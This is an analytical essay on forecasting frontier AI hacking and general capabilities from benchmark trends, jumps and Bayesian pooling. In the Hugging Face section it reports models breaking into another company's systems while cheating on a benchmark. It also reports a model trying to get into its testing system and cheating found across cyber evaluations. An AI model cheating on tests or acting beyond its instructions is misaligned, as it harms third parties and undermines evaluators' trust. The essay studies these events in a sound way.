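AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In a year, that would grow to 45 minutes at the November pace and 94 minutes at the February pace. The two Lyptus rows come from the same study and differ only in where the data start. AISI's February curve starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who instead used every model since 2019 would have made a less accurate forecast despite having more data.

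AISI wrote that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so it would be unfair to say that AISI forecast Mythos Preview's ability wrongly. But people do extend such curves, and anyone who extended either of these would have underestimated it.

### How firm the 4.7 months was

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which implies growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year. This range only measures how much the slope depends on individual past models, not the uncertainty about future ones. The revision from eight months to 4.7 was almost four times the width of the range. A forecast would also have to include tau and the chance that the trend was changing.

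In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gave models a simple agent program and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results would be comparable over time. This limit is tight compared with the 100 million tokens AISI allows in its simulated network attacks, where it thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

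The budget limit affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of ability. Recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a fixed low limit probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Without the limit, however, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

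Even with the limit, few tasks were hard enough to measure the models' ability. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Since repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome, this is closer to six observations than to dozens. A model that could solve only 80% of such tasks would still solve six random ones about a quarter of the time. The results show that both models were above the trend, but give little indication of how far above.

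### Epoch's cyber index

Combining many tests gives a better estimate of the size of the lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) uses a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

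Someone who had scheduled safeguards by the old trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. It arrived in April 2026. Epoch measured both models' leads from the same trend line, so the two estimates share some error. The difference between the models is therefore more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest.

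In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5's successor, was also far above the earlier trend. Luck in a single training run is a poor explanation now that models from two developers have exceeded the trend.

The lead also made it harder to forecast when other developers would catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. If open-weight models instead stayed on the old trend, they would also have to make up Mythos Preview's seven-month lead, and would match it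 between March and June 2027. AISI warned that the lag it measured could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer model whose developer had promised to release the weights, still trailed the leading closed US models.

### Why the size of the jump is uncertain

Epoch distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. The checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and some of the people who said that Mythos Preview was nothing special were citing results from that checkpoint.

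AISI tested both checkpoints on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already called a step up from previous models, completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The newer one completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two were equally able, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. Epoch's index, which draws on many more tasks, is stronger evidence that the checkpoints differed.

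This matters for partial pooling because versions within one "generation" can differ as much as generations usually differ from each other. A forecaster who recorded the early checkpoint's score as Mythos Preview's would have seen a lead closer to GPT-5.5's three months than to the later version's seven, and would have estimated too small a tau from that record. The forecaster should also specify which version they are predicting, because the model a developer eventually releases may be considerably better than the one outsiders first test.

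Saturated tests also hid part of the gap. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference The Decoder reported as within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had also scored near the maximum on two other common tests, Cybench and CyberGym. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which contributed much of Mythos Preview's measured lead. A forecaster who checked a prediction in early April, using only the older tests, would have found a smaller error.

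The newer tests also have uncertain ceilings. ExploitGym uses real software flaws, some of which cannot be used to take control of a program. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 60–70% of the tasks are possible in the standard set-up. Epoch therefore rescales the scores, as it did for FrontierMath, so that 65% counts as perfect. It found that its results hardly changed with any ceiling of 50% or more.

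### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch's index mostly measures how well models build working exploits. Many of its tests also require the model to find the flaw but don't measure that skill separately. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which contributed much of Mythos Preview's lead, give the model a description of the flaw. The evidence for a jump in models' ability to find flaws is much weaker. Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

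However, alongside Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for securing software. Organisations that search far harder will find more flaws even with an unchanged model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library that several AI scanners had reportedly checked before, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms. Results from one library aren't conclusive, but forecasters can use a count of discovered flaws only if they know the search budget.

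The FrontierCyber tests, run by the security company Irregular, measure models' hacking ability on current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found several previously unknown flaws, some with significant potential impact. But GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe ones. Someone who saw only the newer model's results could have dated the ability one generation too late.

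Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 overall. On its narrower exploitation tasks, their average success rates were 91% and 92%. This fits poorly with Epoch's index, which placed GPT-5.6 Sol much further above the trend than GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend, a slightly better successor should have been closer to the trend by the time it came out. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations emphasised different skills. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks and one of the tests in Epoch's index, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 28% of the time, almost matching the 29% of Mythos Preview, whose level Epoch considered a jump.

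### The Hugging Face incident as a test of foresight

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The next day, Epoch argued that although the details would have been hard to predict, existing tests and expert assessments had already shown that frontier models could carry out such an attack when their safeguards were off. Its evidence included AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, which would take human experts several working days. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, likewise concludes that the attack required no jump beyond the ability people already knew about.

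Epoch had published its cyber index and a warning about Mythos Preview's abilities almost six weeks before the disclosure, so this argument is more than hindsight. But nobody cited in the article had given a dated probability for an event of this kind, so there is no forecast to score. The case is also harder to interpret because it involved an unreleased model that outsiders had not tested and that may have done things GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

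The evidence came from direct tests of current models, so it supports inferring real-world ability from a test score, but not predicting a new model's score from older models' scores. Someone who in late 2025 had extended AISI's eight-month trend to July would still have expected much weaker models than the ones that existed by then.

A forecast of ability also does not cover whether a model will use that ability without permission. The benchmark's standard instructions were to use one particular flaw, so attacking another company was well outside the task. There had also been some signs of this behaviour. AISI had described a model that tried to get into the testing system itself when testers accidentally gave it an impossible challenge. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, AISI also reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A forecaster would need a separate prediction for such behaviour,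 based on how often earlier models had cheated or exceeded their instructions.

### Results since September 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra would reach its Critical level. When it released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, it concluded that the model met that threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests.

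| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

By Irregular's measures, OpenAI's models improved slightly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then very greatly from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first improvement would have underestimated the second. The gains were also uneven, with no real improvement in avoiding detection and no success against the hardest targets. On the current version of FrontierCyber, Astra scored 38% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%. Irregular had earlier reported a score of 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol (19 of 197 challenges), but that was on a previous version, so comparing Astra's score with it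 would exaggerate the improvement.

ExploitBench, one of the tests that showed Mythos Preview's lead in June, soon stopped being useful. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on it. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

Anthropic's models improved more slowly after April. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's internal tests. The two developers' jumps came at different times, so the best result from any developer rose more steadily than either company's results. A forecast for the best model from any developer can therefore have a narrower range than a forecast for one developer's next release.

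The newest results come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models, with their safeguards off, had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

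De Zoete's remark is the closest thing to an AISI forecast in this record, and it was wrong in the same direction as the trends. It is hard to estimate the pace of improvement from the test result, because a test that one model always fails and the next always passes shows that ability crossed a level but not how far it moved. Once every run succeeds, time and cost are more informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 over 11 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, took 15.4 hours and $168 over 12. The two models were released about two months apart and both had perfect scores, but they differed by a factor of 2.8 in speed and 2.6 in cost.

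Hacking ability clearly continued to improve by large amounts after April. AISI does not appear to have published a new doubling time since May, so it is unknown whether the time horizon is still doubling in less than 4.7 months. AISI would struggle to calculate a new doubling time from the old tasks, because Mythos Preview had already solved all the longest ones. To measure the current pace, it would have to run new and old models on much longer tasks.

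## Allowing for jumps between generations

The worked example assumes that departures from the trend follow a normal distribution. With a tau of 4, a model 12 points above the trend should then turn up only about once in 740 generations. The hacking results of 2026 suggest that large departures are more common than that. A jump is a departure from the earlier trend that is too large for the ordinary spread between generations to explain. Before adding jumps to a forecast, the forecaster has to remove false ones from the past data, because each false jump inflates the estimate of how often jumps happen.

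### Apparent jumps

A long gap between releases can make steady progress look like a jump. If capability rises by 14 points a year and a developer releases a model every three months, each release will usually gain 3.5 points. If the developer then waits nine months, the next release will gain 10.5 points and still lie exactly on the trend. Plotting scores against release date instead of version number avoids this mistake.

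Unless testers rerun the old model with the new tools, they can also mistake a change in how they elicit capabilities for a jump between generations. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, improved with better supporting software.

A saturated test hides differences between models, which then appear suddenly when testers switch to a harder test. On a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.21, models with capabilities of 165 and 175 would score 98.5% and 99.8%. On an equally steep test with a difficulty of 170, they would score 26% and 74%. This happened with Mythos Preview, whose lead in hacking was hard to see until Epoch AI could include harder tests. Saturation can also leave testers unable to tell whether a jump has occurred. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR called the results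 consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but without an upper limit it could not rule out a larger one.

All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a sudden rise. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three generations, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A forecaster who saw only the first two success rates would be unlikely to expect 35% from the third generation.

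### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not predict it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that such sharp improvements usually came from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same arithmetic results improved smoothly with size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks just by choosing a strict enough measure.

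Later work partly supported both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models do no better than guessing on some tests until their loss on ordinary text falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Smoother scoring therefore removes many apparent jumps, but not all.

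For dangerous capabilities, a jump that comes from the scoring can still matter. An attack on a network may fail unless every step works, so a rise in the success rate from 3% to 35% makes the model more dangerous even if nothing inside it changed suddenly. The dispute's practical lesson is to forecast the reliability of each step, which changes gradually, and then calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives only a rough estimate, since a model may recover from a failed step, or the steps may be harder in combination.

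### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a lasting change in the pace of progress. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

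| Curve | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one straight line, or two that meet at a bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

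Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later models' scores. It fitted each curve to the first four or five models, or slightly more, and predicted the scores of all models in the next six months. It then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. To test how stable the ranking was, it left out one model at a time and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these reruns. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways it prepared the data, such as using only record-setting models or only numbered releases from the three leading American developers.

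The reasoning split did best across the capabilities index, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

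On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The same is true of parts of hacking, but the study did not test hacking.

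Nobody can fit a line to reasoning models until at least two exist. The split therefore shows how a forecaster should have adjusted after the break, but nobody could have used it to predict the break.

### The size of the break, and Claude Fable 5.2

In a later analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had gained 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 of those points and the steeper slope for the rest. Over a year or more, a forecaster who noticed the jump but kept the old slope would have been wrong by far more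 than the size of the jump.

Epoch also published a range with a 90% chance of containing the score of the next record-setting model. For 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 was released, the trend was 167.9 and the range was 164.4 to 173.9. The model scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues describe this score as higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. By the September figures, it was six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it.

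However, Epoch has since refitted the index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* scores that model at 152, up from 150 in the September data, while Gemini 3 Pro has stayed at 153. If the refit also raised scores near the top by two points, Fable 5.2 would be at about 172 on the September scale, well inside the range. Even at 174 it was close to the edge, and one model in 20 should fall above such a range. Fable 5.2 is therefore a possible jump, but not a clear one. It also shares the top of the index with GPT-6.2 Astra, from another developer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks, so a record on the index does not imply an equal advance in practical work.

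### Four trends that fit equally well

Breaks are hard to identify because many curves fit the same history. In the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's software tasks mentioned earlier, four trend shapes predicted whether a model would succeed at a task almost equally well, with average squared errors of about 0.067, but gave very different forecasts.

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the analysis began with fairly recent models. METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the reanalysis's author added the older models, the four curves were, if anything, even harder to tell apart. But the data now also showed a kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. The author thought a line with a bend would look right but didn't try fitting one because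 each run took so long.

A second exchange was about how to define the 80% time horizon. Tasks that take humans equally long differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For the newest model then in the data, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and only 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The METR researcher said METR's method was closer in principle to the random-task version. A statistician who works with METR agreed, but had built a separate Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. These disagreements affect the level of the trend more than its shape. In one of the author's scenarios, changing the definition moved a forecast date by less than a year.

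### The plateau hypothesis

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a slowdown fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a reason. Their second statistical model treats a time horizon as a product of two technologies:

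h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The forecast treats base ability, which is what a model can do without reasoning, and reasoning as following separate S-shaped curves over time. When one technology levels off, another can take over, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless a further breakthrough arrives.

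The statistical evidence for this was weak, as Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge. They judged every curve on the data used to fit it. Their simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they had fitted it to minimise that error. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models more influence.

Later results count against the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. An inflection point in June 2025, when leading models could complete tasks of one and a half to two hours, implies a ceiling of three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released within a day of the paper, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, or about 7 on METR's private tasks alone. The version with two technologies is harder to reject because it allows for new breakthroughs, but the levelling-off it projects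 for the second half of 2026 has not appeared. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

The hypothesis still helps with thinking about jumps. If the trend consists of past breakthroughs, a forecaster who extends it already assumes that more will come at the usual rate. Adding a separate chance for every breakthrough would count some of them twice, so the jump term should cover only breakthroughs larger than those already reflected in the trend.

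### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Developers may also want to know whether their own progress has sped up. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test that divides the recent slope of its capability trend by the earlier slope, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change. It measured capability with its own version of Epoch's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic took the best configuration of each model and dropped models that did not advance its frontier. It then chose an earlier model as the breakpoint and fitted one line up to it and another after it.

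Anthropic ran the test with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the card, lists the slopes used to calculate them. The last column below shows what a single jump would produce if progress were otherwise a steady 15 points a year and Mythos Preview were 6 points above that trend line. The late slope in that column runs from the breakpoint model to Mythos Preview.

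| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope before and after, points a year | Ratio | Ratio from one 6-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 15.7 and 67.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 15.5 and 28.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 14.8 and 29.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A single jump reproduces the pattern fairly well. The ratio is highest for the latest breakpoint mainly because the same rise is spread over fewer months. The test can show that something changed, but with so few models it cannot distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration.

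Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Refitting in this way is a good precaution for any forecaster. Anthropic remained most unsure about which benchmarks to include, because another reasonable selection could have given Mythos Preview a higher or lower score. The score was also imprecise because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model.

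The cause of the rise affects what to expect next. If AI systems had sped up Anthropic's research, each model might speed up development of the next. Anthropic instead attributed the rise to particular advances by human researchers, based on interviews with them, though it said it could not publish the details. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because research also needs computing power.

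Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier trend. Later models at first suggested that this was a one-off rise. According to Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were back on that trend, while Opus 5 was above it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the earlier trend by about as much as other recent Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that the jump had raised the trend line without making it steeper. A forecaster who had applied the full shift to every Claude model from April onward would have overestimated Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

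That conclusion may have come too early. Fable 5.2 then set a record on Epoch's index in November. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled, although most of METR's evidence was redacted. Faster development need not produce an equally steep rise in test scores, and estimating the new slope will take several more releases.

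A jump for one developer may be ordinary progress for the field. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that Naam found Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend across all developers, because Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. Epoch's September data support the general point. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 were two to four points below the line for record-setting models, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it.

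### Heavy-tailed departures

The simplest way to allow for jumps is to replace the normal distribution of departures with one that makes large departures more likely, usually Student's t distribution. Its tails get heavier as a setting called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. The next table compares a normal distribution with a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 4. It ignores uncertainty about the trend.

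| Departure above the trend | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 points | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| More than 20 points | 0.00003% | 0.1% |

Heavy tails barely change the forecast for a threshold 8 points away, but they change it a lot for one 20 points away. If a checkpoint scores far above the trend, a heavy-tailed model also shrinks the score less toward the trend, much as a robust mixture prior does when old and new data conflict.

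Six generations provide almost no information about how heavy the tails are, so the forecaster has to choose the degrees of freedom. The t distribution is also symmetric, so it treats a collapse in ability as just as likely as a leap. A forecast can also use t distributions without allowing for jumps. Epoch's range for the next record uses them only because 13 models are too few to estimate the ordinary scatter exactly.

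### Change points

A change point is a date at which the trend itself changes. If it occurs at time c, the trend becomes

a + b·t before c

a + b·t + J + d·(t − c) from c onward

where J is a one-off rise and d is the change in slope. For the arrival of reasoning models, Epoch's two lines imply a J of 4.7 points and a d of about 8 points a year.

After a break, the forecaster has few models to estimate the new line from. With a tau of 4 and a test error of 3, a trend fitted to six evenly spaced generations has a standard error of 4.7 points in its prediction for the next one. If only three generations have appeared since the break, the standard error rises to 7.6 points. In the worked example, this larger error would put the chance of exceeding 158 at 18%, even if the central forecast stayed at 150.

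Epoch fitted two unrelated lines, so it did no pooling between eras. A forecaster could instead partially pool the slopes by assuming that the new slope comes from a distribution centred on the old one. The estimate then starts near the old slope and moves away from it as new models arrive. Just after a break, this makes the forecast steadier, but too low if progress has become two or three times as fast.

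Change points help a forecaster adapt to a past break. To allow for a future break, the forecaster also needs a probability that one will occur before the new model arrives.

### An explicit chance of a jump

A mixture of two cases can include that probability directly. In one case the new model departs from the trend as usual, and in the other it also receives a jump:

departure = e, with probability 1 − π

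departure = e + J, with probability π

where e ~ N(0, τ²) and J ~ N(μ, σ²)

Here π is the chance of a jump. In the invented example, the trend predicts 150 with a standard error of 2, tau is 4 and the danger threshold is 158. Suppose π is 10%, and jumps have a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5. A jump would move the forecast to 160 and raise its variance from 20 to 20 + 25 = 45. A checkpoint then scores 158 on a test with an error of 3 points.

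| | No jump | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 90% | 10% |
| Forecast before the test | 150 ± 4.5 | 160 ± 6.7 |
| Chance above 158 before the test | 3.7% | 61.7% |
| Probability density of a test score of 158 | 0.0246 | 0.0523 |
| Probability after the test | 81% | 19% |
| Estimate after the test | 155.5 ± 2.5 | 158.3 ± 2.7 |
| Chance above 158 after the test | 16.0% | 54.8% |

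Before the test, the overall chance of exceeding the threshold is

0.9 × 3.7% + 0.1 × 61.7% = 9.5%

compared with about 4% without jumps. Nearly two thirds of the new figure comes from the unlikely case.

The densities in the table show how well each case predicted the score. They come from normal distributions with variances of 20 + 9 = 29 and 45 + 9 = 54, because the test adds its own error. A score of 158 is about twice as likely after a jump as without one, so the probability of a jump becomes

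(0.1 × 0.0523) / (0.1 × 0.0523 + 0.9 × 0.0246) = 19%

and the chance of exceeding the threshold becomes

0.81 × 16.0% + 0.19 × 54.8% = 23%

The same calculation without jumps gave 16%. A checkpoint score of 150 would lower the probability of a jump to 3%, and a score of 166 would raise it to 83%.

Raising tau from 4 to about 5.8 would give the same 9.5%, but the chance of exceeding 170 would be about 0.05%, compared with 0.7% under the mixture. The larger tau would also widen the range downward, although nothing in the example suggests that a very weak model has become more likely.

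### Setting the jump rate

Past data provide very few jumps from which to estimate π. A common starting point treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. After k jumps in n generations, the estimate is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated chance of a jump depends on which models the forecaster counts. Epoch's September analysis contains 23 record-setting models, 13 of them reasoning models, with one clear break between the reasoning models and the others. This gives an estimate of 8%, with a 90% range from 1.5% to 18%. Anthropic had eight models on its frontier before Mythos Preview. Counting Mythos Preview as one jump in nine gives 18%, with a range from 4% to 39%. The next table shows the effect on the invented example.

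| Chance of a jump | Chance above 158 before the test | Chance above 158 after the checkpoint scores 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 23% |
| 20% | 15% | 29% |
| 40% | 27% | 39% |

The size of a jump is just as uncertain. The rises of 4.7 points for reasoning models and 5.8 for Mythos Preview were measured on slightly different scales, but both are well below the example's mean of 10. With a mean of 5 points and the same 10% rate, the chance before the test would be 6.6% instead of 9.5%. But jumps in a single capability, such as hacking, could be larger than jumps in an index that averages many capabilities.

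A rate per generation also becomes misleading when developers change how often they release models. A rate per year avoids this. If jumps happen on average once every two years, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−T/2), which gives 15% for a model due in four months and 39% for one due in a year.

The forecaster should estimate tau and the jump rate together, because otherwise one past jump can raise both. The forecast can also depend heavily on how the forecaster interprets a single result. In the earlier example, five generations departed from the trend by 3 points and a sixth by 10, which gave a tau of 3.9 and a 3% chance of exceeding 158. If the forecaster treats the sixth generation as a jump, tau falls to zero, because test error can explain the other five departures. The chance of exceeding 158 is then about 6% if another jump of the size assumed above has a 10% chance,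 and 16% if it has the 25% chance that the formula gives for one jump in six.

Jumps at different developers are also unlikely to be independent. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 27%. If jumps mostly come from methods that all three discover or copy at about the same time, that chance is closer to 10%, but a jump at one developer is then a strong reason to expect jumps at the others. For instance, several companies released reasoning models within months of o1.

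Evidence about the model being forecast should usually outweigh these historical rates. A developer knows whether it has changed its training method and can try the change on small models first. An outsider can ask experts how likely such a change is. A rate of 2% may be reasonable if nothing important has changed since the last release, but even 20% could be too low if the developer is using a method that it expects to improve hacking in particular.

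## Comparing, combining and testing the three approaches

Hierarchical pooling, compute extrapolation and expert judgment need different data and fail in different circumstances.

| | Hierarchical pooling | Compute extrapolation | Expert elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Comparable scores from several generations | True compute, size and amount of text for several similar models | A precise question and informed people |
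| Earliest stage | Before training, given a likely release date | Once the developer has a training plan | Any time |
| Uncertainty reported | A full range, which depends on the prior for tau | Often a single curve with no range | A full range, if the organisers ask for one |
| When training methods change | Forecasts too low unless it includes jumps | Forecasts too low, especially after new reinforcement learning | Can adjust at once, if panellists know of the change |
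| Who can check it | Anyone who has the scores and the code | Mainly the developer | Anyone can score the answers, but nobody can rerun the reasoning |

For outsiders, compute extrapolation is now the weakest of the three approaches because they lack the data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. Disclosure depends on the developer and the year, so a forecaster can't assume that systems with missing data resemble the others. A developer's own scaling curves are probably its best guide to gradual improvement.

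Only experts can account for a new training method before anyone has results from it, but their benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low. Hierarchical pooling has no published record on dangerous capabilities, but it can incorporate the other two kinds of evidence.

### One model for all the evidence

To combine the approaches, the forecaster adds training compute and a possible jump to the earlier equation:

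yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + c·log₁₀Fᵢ + mⱼ + eᵢ + zᵢJᵢ + rᵢ

Fᵢ is the model's training compute, and zᵢ is 1 if the model jumps (with probability π) and 0 otherwise. The other terms are as before. Each kind of evidence enters in one place. Compute moves the centre of the forecast, the panel's judgments set the priors on tau and π, and a checkpoint's test result is a measurement y.

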